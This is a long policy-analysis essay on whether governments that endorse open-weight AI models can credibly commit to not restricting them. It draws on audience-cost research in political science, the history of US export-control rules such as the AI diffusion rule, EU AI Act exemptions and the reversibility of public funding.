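Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, argued that voters treat a broken commitment as evidence of incompetence. In his model, a leader's ability affects how a crisis turns out, voters judge leaders by the outcome, and only the least competent leaders make false promises, so breaking a promise loses votes. For a government that has endorsed open weights, the loss depends on what voters think a competent government would have foreseen. Restricting them after a surprising attack may look like good management, but restricting them after years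 of public expert warnings makes the earlier endorsement look careless.

Guisinger and Smith (2002) argue in *Honest Threats* that breaking a promise damages a state's credibility abroad. Other countries believe a state's statements only while it has a record of honesty, so leaders keep their word in order to be believed next time. If the record belongs to the individual leader, citizens gain by removing a leader caught bluffing, because the successor starts with a clean record. If it belongs to the country, the successor inherits the damaged record. This account fits open weights better than the other three. Foreign ministries and companies that built on American models after American officials recommended them would have a real grievance if the United States reversed its position, and could take the next recommendation less seriously.

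In the remaining account, from Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), punishment is a bargaining tool. If voters are known to punish leaders who back down, a leader can tell a foreign counterpart that concessions are politically impossible, and the counterpart offers more. The equivalent for open weights would be a public that punishes its government for restricting them because a reputation for doing so persuades other countries to adopt the country's models. This would require a lot of strategic thinking from voters, most of whom have never heard of the issue.

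Experiments have begun to separate these accounts. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) describes research in which Americans also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, although Americans had no stake in those leaders' reputations. If people simply dislike inconsistency in anyone and on any subject, the dislike should extend to technology policy, provided they notice the inconsistency.

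### Audiences without elections

Fearon argued that democracies face higher audience costs than autocracies, which implies that a Chinese endorsement binds its government less than an American one does. Weeks (2008) disputed this, and Tarar and Leventoğlu report her statistical evidence that certain autocracies face audience costs as high as those in democracies.

Weeks argues that a few dozen insiders can be an audience, just as an electorate can, if they are able to act together. A minister who wants the leader gone will act only if enough colleagues do too, because anyone who acts alone risks prison. Insiders can sound each other out safely when the leader does not personally control the secret police, and they have less to fear from a change of leader when their jobs do not depend on one person. The officials who removed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 secured the KGB's support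 beforehand, and nearly all of them kept their posts afterwards. Nobody could have removed Stalin this way, because he personally controlled the secret police.

Foreign governments also have to see that the leader can be removed, though they don't need to know what insiders think about the policy in question. When Weeks separated autocracies by these features, democracies signalled resolve no better than most of them. Personal dictatorships, certain monarchies and unstable regimes did worse. New democracies also did worse, because outsiders can't yet tell whether their rules will hold.

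China's place in this scheme depends on how far Xi Jinping personally controls appointments and the security services. The estimates that put China alongside democracies with rivals use data that end in 2007, before he took power. Even if Xi's colleagues could punish him for breaking a promise on open weights, they would try only if they cared enough about the issue. Officials who run industrial policy might care enough, but security officials would probably welcome a restriction.

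Jessica Chen Weiss, in 2013 work on China, described how an authoritarian government can signal its intentions to other countries by allowing or preventing nationalist protests. These protests are dangerous for the government because they may turn against it, and suppressing them makes it look unpatriotic. If it lets people march against a foreign country, it takes that risk in full view of foreign diplomats and makes it harder for itself to concede. Preventing protests signals that it wants to settle. China allowed protests after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and prevented them in 2001 after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter.

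Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, object that "audience costs" is too broad a term if it covers letting the public voice hawkish views, since those citizens would resent a concession even if the leader had threatened nothing. People don't hold street protests over model weights, so the nearest equivalent would be Chinese censors allowing developers to attack a proposed restriction openly. That would be informative because censors could easily prevent it.

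### A promise of restraint at home

Snyder and Borghard stress a distinction from Fearon's paper that matters even more for domestic policy. A leader who backs down loses whatever was at stake in the dispute, however early they do it. The audience cost is the additional penalty for having made the threat. Developers would be furious about a licensing rule even if no official had ever praised open weights. That anger deters governments, and the endorsement adds to it only what researchers call a consistency effect, the disapproval that the broken promise itself causes.

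An endorsement also differs from a crisis in that no opponent is standing firm and audience costs don't rise week by week. If anything, they fall as people forget. A government that endorsed open weights in July 2025 and then said nothing more about them would probably have faced lower audience costs for reversing a year later than a month later, unless it had repeated the promise or others had come to rely on it.

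The closest parallel in the crisis literature to a promise not to restrict open weights is a promise to stay out of a conflict, since both are promises not to act. *Backing Out or Backing In* found that American presidents lose support for breaking promises to stay out, though less than for dropping threats. Leaders who break a promise on open weights would therefore probably lose support too, but less than they would for dropping a threat.

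*Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* (2016) argues that audience costs can help when one side doesn't know what the other wants, but that theory gives no reason to expect them to matter in conflicts where the problem is that a state can't bind itself against future temptation. An endorsement of open weights faces both problems, but the inability to commit looks more serious because of the power shift problem.

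### Whether an endorsement meets the conditions

An endorsement creates an audience cost only if the government has made a clear commitment and an attentive audience can punish the government for breaking it, sees the breach, and does not accept an excuse.

Most endorsements are too unclear to create audience costs. An earlier survey of twentieth-century crises, cited by Snyder and Borghard, supports Reiter's point that states avoid tying their hands. It found no case in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed. President Eisenhower's administration, for instance, promised to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing." Statements on open weights are even vaguer. The American Action Plan backed open models, but a government could keep funding and praising them while requiring a licence for the three strongest. Officials could then claim, with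 some justification, that they had kept their word. Xi's speech in July 2026, which paired encouragement with a warning, committed him to even less.

The audience for a government's promise on open-weight AI is small and divided. Developers follow the subject closely, but they are few, and their power comes mostly from money and lobbying rather than votes. Foreign adopters can punish a government by choosing another country's models, though they may have already downloaded what they need. Ordinary voters could do the most damage, but they follow the subject least. In the United States, a second-term president cannot run again, so any electoral penalty falls on the party.

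How visible a breach is depends on its form. Developers would notice a published rule against releasing weights within hours, but they might never notice officials privately asking a company to hold a model back, because they wouldn't miss a model that was never released. The White House's decision not to publish its testing framework made informal changes like this harder to detect. An audience cost may therefore make restriction less visible without preventing it. This matters for forecasting questions that resolve only on a formal act, because a well-publicised endorsement might lower the probability of a binding rule while leaving the probability of informal pressure unchanged, or even raising it.

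The last condition is the hardest to meet. Snyder and Borghard collect the excuses that leaders have used to escape their threats, and most of them are easy to adapt to endorsements. Just as a leader may argue that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, an official can argue that the endorsement was never about models this powerful. Leaders may also claim to have carried out a threat through some milder action, and an official can similarly point to a simplified licence as support for openness.

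A government that has endorsed open weights also has a better excuse for breaking its promise, which is new information about risk. It will nearly always have this excuse, because each generation of models can do things the last could not, and the excuse will often be true. GLM 5.3's Firefox exploits gave any government that had endorsed open weights in 2025 a respectable reason to reconsider. Voters tend to forgive leaders who change course for such a reason, and many would think worse of a government that ignored new evidence than of one that broke its word.

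The government can't call a danger new if it named that danger when it made the promise, and its claim of surprise is less convincing if experts had already published the evidence. The excuse also doesn't justify restricting small models along with the dangerous ones, and developers would point that out. A forecaster can check each of these points against the text of the endorsement and the record at the time.

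The penalty applies only if every condition holds, so the chances multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full penalty would be 8. The chance is 0.3 that the wording covers the eventual restriction, 0.5 that an audience able to punish cares, 0.8 that it sees the breach, and 0.2 that it rejects the excuse, each assuming the earlier conditions hold. The expected penalty is then about 0.2. In the previous section's model, restricting after a shock was worth 10, so a government facing so small a penalty would endorse open weights for almost any benefit and abandon them when the shock came.

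A much better promise, one that named the bad case in advance and that allies relied on, might raise the chances to 0.9, 0.8, 1 and 0.5. The expected penalty would then be 2.9, still far below 10. The full penalty would have to be about 28 to hold the government to that promise after the shock.

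## What experiments and case studies show about audience costs

A government that has endorsed open weights will hesitate to restrict them only if it expects somebody to punish it for breaking its promise. Political scientists have tried for decades to measure this kind of punishment, known as audience costs, nearly always by studying military threats. Survey researchers find it easily, but historians who search the records of real crises find hardly any, and much of their disagreement is about which of them is looking in the right place.

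### The penalty in surveys

Michael Tomz (2007) avoided the selection problem that Schultz had described by randomly assigning American adults in a survey to read different stories about one country invading another. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to send troops if the attack continued, but sent none when it did. The United States stayed out in both stories, so any difference in approval comes from making the threat and dropping it.

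The gap was 16 percentage points. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motives and military power, and how far the president escalated. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions, grew as the president escalated further, and was especially clear among politically active citizens. When he asked people why they disapproved, 72 percent complained that the president had said one thing and done another.

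Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, ran an audience-cost experiment and three other well-known experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. The results held up well in every country, but all seven are democracies.

In October 2025, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026, *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*) asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that the leader of "Country A", which was either a democracy or a dictatorship, wanted an American military base out of a neighbouring country. The leader either made no threat, or threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. Participants expected the leader's approval among Country A's own people to be 28.6 points lower after the empty threat than after no threat. The expected drop was almost the same for a democracy (27.1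 points) as for a dictatorship (30.0 points).

If foreigners read promises about AI in the same way, they would see a Chinese endorsement of open weights as about as binding as an American one. But the respondents were Americans guessing about an invented public. Their guesses don't show whether a real dictator's subjects disapprove, or whether their disapproval reaches anyone who can act on it.

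### What people are punishing

In Tomz's design, one president threatens war and backs down while the other stays out from the start, so some people may be reacting to the threat itself rather than to the inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two reactions by adding a president who makes the threat and carries it out. That president is consistent, so any approval lost relative to staying out must come from the belligerence. Any further loss for the president who backs down is the penalty for inconsistency. They concluded that the traditional design may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two reactions varies a good deal with who the leader's supporters are.

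The same confusion could arise with open weights. Suppose a survey found that people disapprove more of a government that endorsed open models and then restricted them than of one that restricted them without having endorsed them. Some of the extra disapproval would come from people who thought the endorsement was reckless. They would welcome the restriction, so their disapproval would not deter officials from imposing it.

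Audience costs may also come from perceived incompetence. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs*, argue that earlier surveys confused incompetence with inconsistency, because people who learn only that the president backed down have to guess why. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Nomikos put the drop in approval due to incompetence at 28 percent, far more than the drop due to inconsistency. The measured audience cost changed when the researchers told people whether Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. For example, people who expected success approved less of a president who had simply stayed out, so the one who backed down looked less bad by comparison.

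This supports Smith's account, in which the penalty reflects a judgment about competence. It also means that a government could keep its word on open weights and still lose support if attackers used a model it had declined to restrict.

Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) studies trade, which is much closer to technology policy than an invasion is. Respondents judged a trade decision, and some learned that it broke an international agreement. Those with firm views on trade cared little about the broken agreement because they judged the decision by whether they liked the policy. The agreement mattered more to people without firm views.

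That is awkward for anyone who hopes that an endorsement of open weights will tie a government's hands. Open-source developers, AI companies and security officials hold firm views on open weights, so by Chaudoin's result they would judge a restriction on its merits and give little thought to what the government had said before. The people who would mind the broken word are those with no particular opinion on model weights, and very few of them will ever learn that the government gave its word. (Tomz's politically active citizens are no counterexample, since one can follow politics closely and have no settled opinion on an invented invasion.)

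### Breaking a promise not to act

Nearly all the experiments concern threats to do something. The exception, *Backing Out or Backing In* by Levy, McKoy, Poast and Wallace, studies broken promises to stay out of a conflict.

They recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014 and divided them at random into six groups of about 370. Everyone read about the same invasion. The president either promised to stay out or threatened to step in, and then either kept to that or did the opposite. In two of the groups, the president changed course after receiving new information that doing so was in the country's interest, and military experts agreed. The figures below are the percentages who approved.

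| What the president said at first | Stayed out in the end | Used force in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out | 51 | 41 |
| Promised to stay out, then cited new information | – | 51 |
| Threatened to use force | 29 | 53 |
| Threatened to use force, then cited new information | 65 | – |

Isolating the effect of consistency requires comparing presidents who ended up with the same policy. Among presidents who used force, the one who had promised not to got 41 percent approval and the one who had said all along that he would got 53 percent, so breaking the promise lowered approval by 12 points (95 percent confidence interval, 4 to 19). Among presidents who stayed out, dropping an earlier threat to use force lowered approval by 22 points (interval, 16 to 30).

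The policy effect, the difference between the two presidents who kept their word, was close to zero (53 against 51). On average, respondents were indifferent between fighting and staying out. This made a consistency effect easier to find, because there was hardly any policy preference to offset it.

A president deciding whether to break a promise is instead choosing between keeping it (51) and breaking it (41). Breaking it loses 12 points for the inconsistency and gains 2 for the policy, a net loss of 10. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) made a similar point about Tomz's experiment, which showed that audience costs exist but didn't measure them against the political cost of going to war. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether a threat is credible. For open weights, the missing comparison is with the approval a government would gain or lose by restricting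 them. If a frightening attack made restriction popular enough to add 15 points, a 12-point loss for inconsistency would still leave the government 3 points better off for breaking its word.

Levy and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the public punished the broken promise less than the dropped threat. First, the threat had a stated condition ("if the attack continued") and the promise had none, so people may have understood it as a promise to stay out "at this time". Second, respondents may have supplied an excuse themselves. They were 8 points more likely to think the president had probably received new information when the president went in after promising to stay out than when the president backed out of a threat. Both explanations would apply to a general statement of support for open models, which usually has no stated conditions and which the public would expect a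 government to revisit after a shock.

In follow-up questions, dropping a threat raised the share of respondents who thought the president incompetent by more than 30 points. Breaking a promise to stay out raised it by only 8 points and did little harm to respondents' view of America's reputation. But both kinds of inconsistency raised the share who doubted that other countries would believe future American promises by more than 30 points. This suggests that foreign adopters are the audience to watch for open weights.

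Unfortunately, the result may not be solid. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in July and August 2021. The cost of dropping a threat came back. The cost of breaking a promise to stay out did not, and citizens supported that president no less than a consistent one. The replicators suggest that the importance of inconsistency may be overstated, or that it may depend on the period and the context. (American troops were leaving Afghanistan that summer, which may have coloured people's answers about intervention, though it's hard to say in which direction.)

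One survey found an effect of 12 points and another found none, so a best guess of about 6 points seems reasonable, as does considerable doubt about whether there is any effect. The closest experimental parallel to a promise not to regulate is also the weakest result in this literature.

### How far an excuse goes

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) tested the most natural excuse for a leader who backs down, that the facts have changed. Among their respondents, 33 percent approved of a president who stayed out of the conflict from the start, and 39 percent approved of one who threatened to go in and then backed down after receiving new information. The 6-point difference wasn't statistically significant, so the cautious interpretation is that the excuse eliminated the penalty for backing down.

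Levy and colleagues borrowed the wording and found an even larger effect for dropped threats. A president who backed down citing new information got 65 percent approval, 14 points more than one who never made a threat. For a president who broke a promise to stay out, the excuse raised approval from 41 to 51 percent. That cut the penalty from 12 points to 2, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The earlier worked example assumed a 0.2 chance that an excuse is rejected, which is close to the sixth of the penalty that remained here.

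The excuse in these surveys was unusually good, though, because respondents read as fact that new information had arrived and that the experts agreed with the president. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the two parts separately and found that each softened the penalty, new intelligence slightly more than expert agreement. A government that restricted open weights after a cyberattack could cite the attack as new information, but experts would not all agree with the restriction. Some researchers would say publicly that it was pointless because the weights had already spread, and the affected companies would pay to publicize that view.

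Thinner excuses also work to some extent. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) found in *Is There a Trump Effect* that a president could reduce the penalty merely by describing backing down as "in America's interest." Outside foreign policy, Joshua Robison studied politicians who change their positions on issues. He argued that an explanation can persuade some citizens to adopt the new position or give them a better view of the politician's motives, and he presented evidence for both effects from two large experiments.

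The first of Robison's two routes would probably matter a lot for open weights. A politician who changes sides on abortion or taxes is arguing against opinions voters have held for years. Most people have no opinion on model weights, so an official who explains that a new generation of models is dangerous may be giving them the first argument they have heard on the subject.

### Partisanship

Most of these surveys describe a president with no name and often no party, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed.

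Evers, Fisher and Schaaf ran an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition in which the leader was Barack Obama, Donald Trump or simply "the President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump about equally for an empty threat, and the leader's identity made little difference to the logic of the punishment. This suggests that audience costs survive polarisation.

Jared McDonald, Sarah Croco and Candace Turitto (2019) concluded nearly the opposite about Trump's changes of position. According to the University of Maryland's summary of their work, scholars generally find that Americans disapprove of leaders who go back on their commitments, but opinions of Trump were so entrenched that his reversals didn't change views of him or his policies.

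The two findings are compatible if people can dislike how a leader handled one episode without changing their view of the leader. The standard audience-cost question asks about the handling of the situation, right after people read the story. Timing may also matter, since Trump had no record in office in late 2016, and nearly everyone had made up their minds about him by 2019. The later finding is more relevant to a forecaster, because a loss of general support is what might deter a president, and voters already know a second-term president very well.

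Tariffs are a useful comparison because Trump's reversals were public. *Trade Rage* (Casler and Clark 2021) starts from his habit of threatening tariffs and only sometimes imposing them. On December 1, 2018, for instance, he postponed a planned increase until at least early March, and by late February he had extended the deadline indefinitely. If each retreat had carried a high audience cost, we would expect him to threaten less often or stop backing down. He did neither, which suggests that he expected the audience cost to be small, or at least smaller than the cost of the tariffs.

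### What the archives show

Case studies of real crises have mostly found little evidence of audience costs. Snyder and Borghard reviewed crises since 1945, looking most closely at the Suez crisis, the Iran hostage crisis, the war between China and India, and the Cuban missile crisis. They found hardly any evidence that audience costs had affected the outcome. In the few cases where such costs played a minor part, the public was already hawkish and had often pushed the leader into making the threat. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. People cared about the policy, and complained about inconsistency when they also disliked the policy the leader had settled on.

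For open-weight AI, this means the groups most likely to accuse a government of betrayal are those that lobbied for the endorsement. A forecaster who counts their anger as a penalty for breaking a promise, and their lobbying as separate opposition to the reversal, is counting the same thing twice.

Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined great-power crises that included Fashoda in 1898, Agadir in 1911 and Cuba in 1962, and he too found little sign of the audience-cost mechanism. His evidence on Cuba is especially damaging to the theory because Fearon used President Kennedy's televised speech as an example when he introduced it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, doesn't seem to have seriously considered American domestic politics, and a domestic penalty can't make a threat more believable if the other side doesn't notice it.

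Several statistical studies had seemed to support the theory by finding that democracies do better in crises. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) found that the usual datasets contained few threats of any kind, and few successful threats by democracies. When they used a dataset of actual threats, democracies were no more successful than other states.

Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of the doubts about the theory but aren't convinced by the historians, mainly because archives are a poor place to look for evidence. A leader who gives a speech to create a political penalty for backing down has good reason not to write that down, because the public might not punish a retreat if it knew about the plan. Many leaders may also know by instinct that retreat would look bad and never spell it out. And historians can't trace a retreat that never happened because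 a leader feared the penalty.

This is a fair defence, but it works mainly by making the theory hard to test, and Gartzke and Lupu concede that critics can hold that difficulty against it. They think the theory's weakest assumption is that the public knows enough about what leaders say and do. Most people know little about foreign policy, and journalists may not report the commitments that matter. If that is a problem for military crises, which lead the news for days, it is a much bigger one for a paragraph in an AI strategy.

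Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco offer a different reply, based on penalties they inferred from countries' behaviour. Across 179 pairs of countries, they found that every country in their sample faced a penalty for backing down. In 75 percent of the pairs, a higher penalty for one country made its opponent concede more often. The correlation between a country's democracy score and its estimated penalty was only 0.18 in absolute value. On their scale, the penalty averaged 14 for the group of countries with rivals that includes the United States. It averaged 12 for autocracies with legal provisions for removing the leader, which include China, and 8 for autocracies without them.

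These numbers are the best evidence that something restrains governments in real disputes. They are weaker evidence about promises, because a government that restricts its own developers isn't backing down to an opponent, so most of what Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco measured would be absent.

The selection problem also means that the survey and archival findings can both be correct. Leaders might lose 12 points for breaking an average promise at a random moment with no explanation, but almost nothing for the promises they actually break, at a time they choose and with an explanation ready. An official considering a restriction on open weights will weigh its benefits against the smaller loss, because the official also chooses the timing.

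### What officials themselves expect

A penalty from voters deters a government only as far as its officials expect it, and they could overestimate or underestimate it. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2016), in *No False Promises*, asked 95 high-level American policy elites to consider international agreements that their own government might later fail to honour. The more likely the failure, the less willing they were to join. They were reluctant even where nobody could impose a penalty, so formal enforcement didn't explain this. Those who gave more weight to the future were the most reluctant.

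Experienced officials seem to dislike making promises they expect to break, so an endorsement is some evidence of current intentions even when nothing would punish a reversal. However, the elites were thinking about joining international agreements, and an official who helps draft a strategy document with a friendly passage on open models may not feel that anyone has promised anything. The finding also concerns intentions at the moment of joining. An administration that endorsed open weights in good faith in July 2025 could still change its mind after GLM 5.3.

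### A promise that few voters have heard

None of these experiments asked about AI. In all of them, paid participants read about the promise and the breach within a few sentences of each other. That is the largest difference between the surveys and an actual reversal on open weights, and it is easy to estimate roughly.

Suppose that a government requires a licence to publish the strongest models, and that 3 percent of voters learn of both the rule and the earlier endorsement. The 3 percent is invented, but it is not low for this subject. If the consistency effect among those voters is the 12 points that Levy and colleagues found, the government's overall approval falls by 0.36 of a point. If the government has an excuse as good as the one in their survey, approval falls by 0.06 of a point, and no national poll could detect either drop.

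Meanwhile, far more people would hear about whatever prompted the rule. If 30 percent of voters learn that the government acted after an attack, and approval among them rises by 5 points, the government gains 1.5 points overall. That gain is several times the loss from appearing inconsistent. The rule could also lower approval, for instance if it took away tools that many people used every day, but voters would then be angry about losing the tools rather than about the inconsistency.

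Partisanship would reduce the small number further, because most people who dislike the government already disapprove of it and can't disapprove much more, and most of its supporters will accept the explanation.

The estimate depends heavily on how many people know about the broken promise. If an opposition party or a few large companies campaigned on it and 40 percent of voters heard about it, the government would lose 4.8 points without an excuse and 0.8 with one, based on the same 12 points. The larger loss would matter in an election year. It would require a clear quotation from a prominent leader, a restriction that ordinary people noticed, and an opponent with the money and motive to connect the two. Forecasters can watch for each of these. As of late 2026, the American endorsement was a passage in a long strategy document, and an opposition party that wanted tighter rules on AI would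 have little reason to attack the government for adopting them.

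## Laws, money and organised interests that make a promise harder to reverse

Voters are unlikely to punish a government for restricting open-weight models after praising them. Officials may still find it hard to reverse course if they have to repeal a law, abandon a programme or fight companies that build their business on published weights. These obstacles remain even if everyone forgets the original speech, and a forecaster can look most of them up.

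### From a speech to a statute

A speech is the easiest endorsement to undo. The leader who gave it, or any successor, can say something different the next day.

A strategy document takes longer to produce because agencies have to agree on it, but the administration that published it can replace it or stop carrying it out. Work done in its name can also be dropped quietly. According to Tom's Hardware, the US government sent a draft rule on exports of AI hardware for interagency review in late February 2026, under the label "AI Action Plan Implementation". The entry disappeared from the public tracking site in March without explanation, and an official told Reuters that the proposal had never got past an early draft.

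Guidance is an agency's published interpretation of the rules it enforces, and the agency can change it at any time. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, advised that selling computing power over the internet did not count as an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. In November 2026 it issued a rule that narrowed the opinion to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries' data centres. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

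The 2009 opinion lasted almost 18 years, yet BIS overrode it with very little procedure. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the new rule on November 16 and it took effect on November 19, with public comments to follow. A policy can last a long time just because nobody with power wants to change it, so its age is weak evidence that changing it would be hard.

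An executive order binds federal agencies until a president signs a revocation. The voluntary American testing scheme of 2026 rests on an executive order. How long such orders last depends a lot on who wins the next election.

Agency rules bind companies as well as officials. To issue one, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, respond to public comments and publish a final rule, which often takes a year or more. Repealing a rule means going through the same steps, and American courts expect the agency to explain the change and to consider people who relied on the old policy.

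Export controls are the obvious legal tool for restricting model weights, and officials can impose or lift them faster than any other because they avoid most of these procedural constraints. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites a provision of the 2018 export-control statute that lets BIS change its rules without prior notice and comment. The provision also shields these decisions from the usual court review, although a developer could still bring a constitutional claim. The suspended rule, from September 2025, extended controls to the affiliates of companies on a restricted list. BIS suspended it for a year about six weeks after publishing it, and later prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

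A government can restrict a model faster with a letter to one company than with a rule. Khawam recounts that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

Only a legislature can repeal a statute. In the United States, both chambers of Congress have to pass a new law, usually with 60 of the 100 senators willing to end debate, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. That can take years, and often it never happens.

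Congress can also strike down agency rules through a fast-track procedure. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies have to send it their new rules, and it has 60 days to disapprove them. If a disapproval becomes law, the rule is void and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form", as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains. So if Congress struck down a licensing rule for model weights this way, officials would need a new statute to bring it back. Forecasters should treat such a disapproval as a far stronger commitment than speeches. But presidents rarely sign resolutions against their own agencies' rules, so the procedure mostly works just after the White House changes party.

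### What became of the 2025 diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule limited exports of advanced AI chips and created a new control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies would need a licence to send these weights to most countries. According to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume that applications should be refused.

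The AI Diffusion Rule did not control open-weight models, however capable they were. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). That makes sense, because anyone could download a better open model instead. But each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control, giving security officials a growing reason to worry about the strongest open releases. The guidelines for approved data centres, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), ended with a clause that nothing in them should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code."

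According to Milbank's summary, the Commerce Department based the exemption on the government's "present assessment" of the balance between the risks and benefits of open-weight models. In central-bank terms this is Delphic guidance, which is a judgment rather than a commitment. The judgment was about the models of January 2025, and BIS could have narrowed the exemption as soon as that judgment changed without breaking a promise.

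Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025, but on May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia and other companies had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). None of these complaints was about open weights, and the exemption for open-weight models ended only because the whole rule was rescinded.

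The legal position was less clear than the announcement. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued a year after the announcement, GAO found that the diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. It concluded that the planned repeal was not yet a final act, but that the order not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule that Congress should have received. GAO also noted that the department had issued two versions of the announcement, one describing the rescission as "announced" and the other as "initiated".

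Pillsbury advised exporters that the rule remained legally in force and that the government has five years to bring a case. BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, in the same measure that restricted remote access to chips. A company that sent controlled weights abroad before then had no legal protection and was relying on officials not to enforce the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that nobody had ever enforced it. The question "Will the United States rescind the diffusion rule by the end of 2025?" would therefore have had two defensible answers, yes according to the newspapers and no according to the legal code.

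Losing their specific exemption changed nothing in practice for developers who publish weights, because they needed no licence before or after. But an administration that wants to control weights no longer has to repeal that exemption first. American export rules still generally exclude published technology, but that exclusion is also a regulation, which BIS can amend.

### What the EU AI Act protects

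The European Union wrote its exemptions into the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments adopted in 2024. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use, is exempt from the first two duties but not the others. The licence must let others use, modify and distribute the model, so a release for research use only does not qualify.

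Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

These benefits are modest, and the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", don't get the exemption from Article 53. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of those models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are public. The Act doesn't forbid publishing such weights, but a developer who has published them has few ways to reduce a risk that appears later.

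To repeal the exemption, the European Commission would have to propose an amendment, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, would have to agree on it. That usually takes more than a year. Changing who benefits is much easier. The Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months (either can extend the period by another three). It can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Even if the Commission does nothing, the exemption covers a smaller share of leading models each time developers move to larger training runs.

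Forecasters can therefore learn little from a promise's legal form until they know which models it covers. The American rule exempted open models of any strength but lasted only four months. The European exemption is hard to repeal, but it doesn't cover the models that worry officials most. When a European commissioner next praises open source, it helps to check whether the models in question fall below the threshold at which the exemption stops applying.

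### How much public money is at stake

Governments can also tie themselves to open models by funding them through research grants, free computing time or purchases for their own agencies. Most of a large budget is a sunk cost, so it is a weaker commitment than it looks. Officials considering a restriction should instead weigh the value it would destroy from then on.

These amounts can differ widely. Suppose there is a programme of 1 billion dollars, and the government stops developers from publishing new models above some level of capability.

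| Spending | Spent so far (millions of dollars) | Lost because of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 400 | 40, to switch them to other work |
| Training open models | 300 | 60, for a finished model that nobody can now publish |
| Moving agencies to self-hosted open models | 200 | 100, in savings that depended on newer releases |
| Shared datasets and testing tools | 100 | 0, because closed developers can use them |

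The restriction would waste 200 million dollars, a fifth of the total. If it applied only to models stronger than any that agencies use, the migration would still pay for itself and the loss would be about 100 million. Chips are the biggest expense and would keep nearly all their value, so announcing a huge computing budget "for open models" commits a government much less than the size of the budget suggests.

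Money promised but not yet spent does even less to make a policy hard to reverse. Congress approves most research funding one year at a time, and federal contracts usually let the government cancel for its own convenience if it pays for the work done so far.

Much of the government support for open models has also been requested but not yet provided. In July 2026, more than thirty technology companies and organisations were asking Washington for wider access to computing and investment in shared training data. The Energy Department already has its Genesis Open Models Initiative, and forecasters could usefully track whether its budget grows and whether agencies come to depend on its models.

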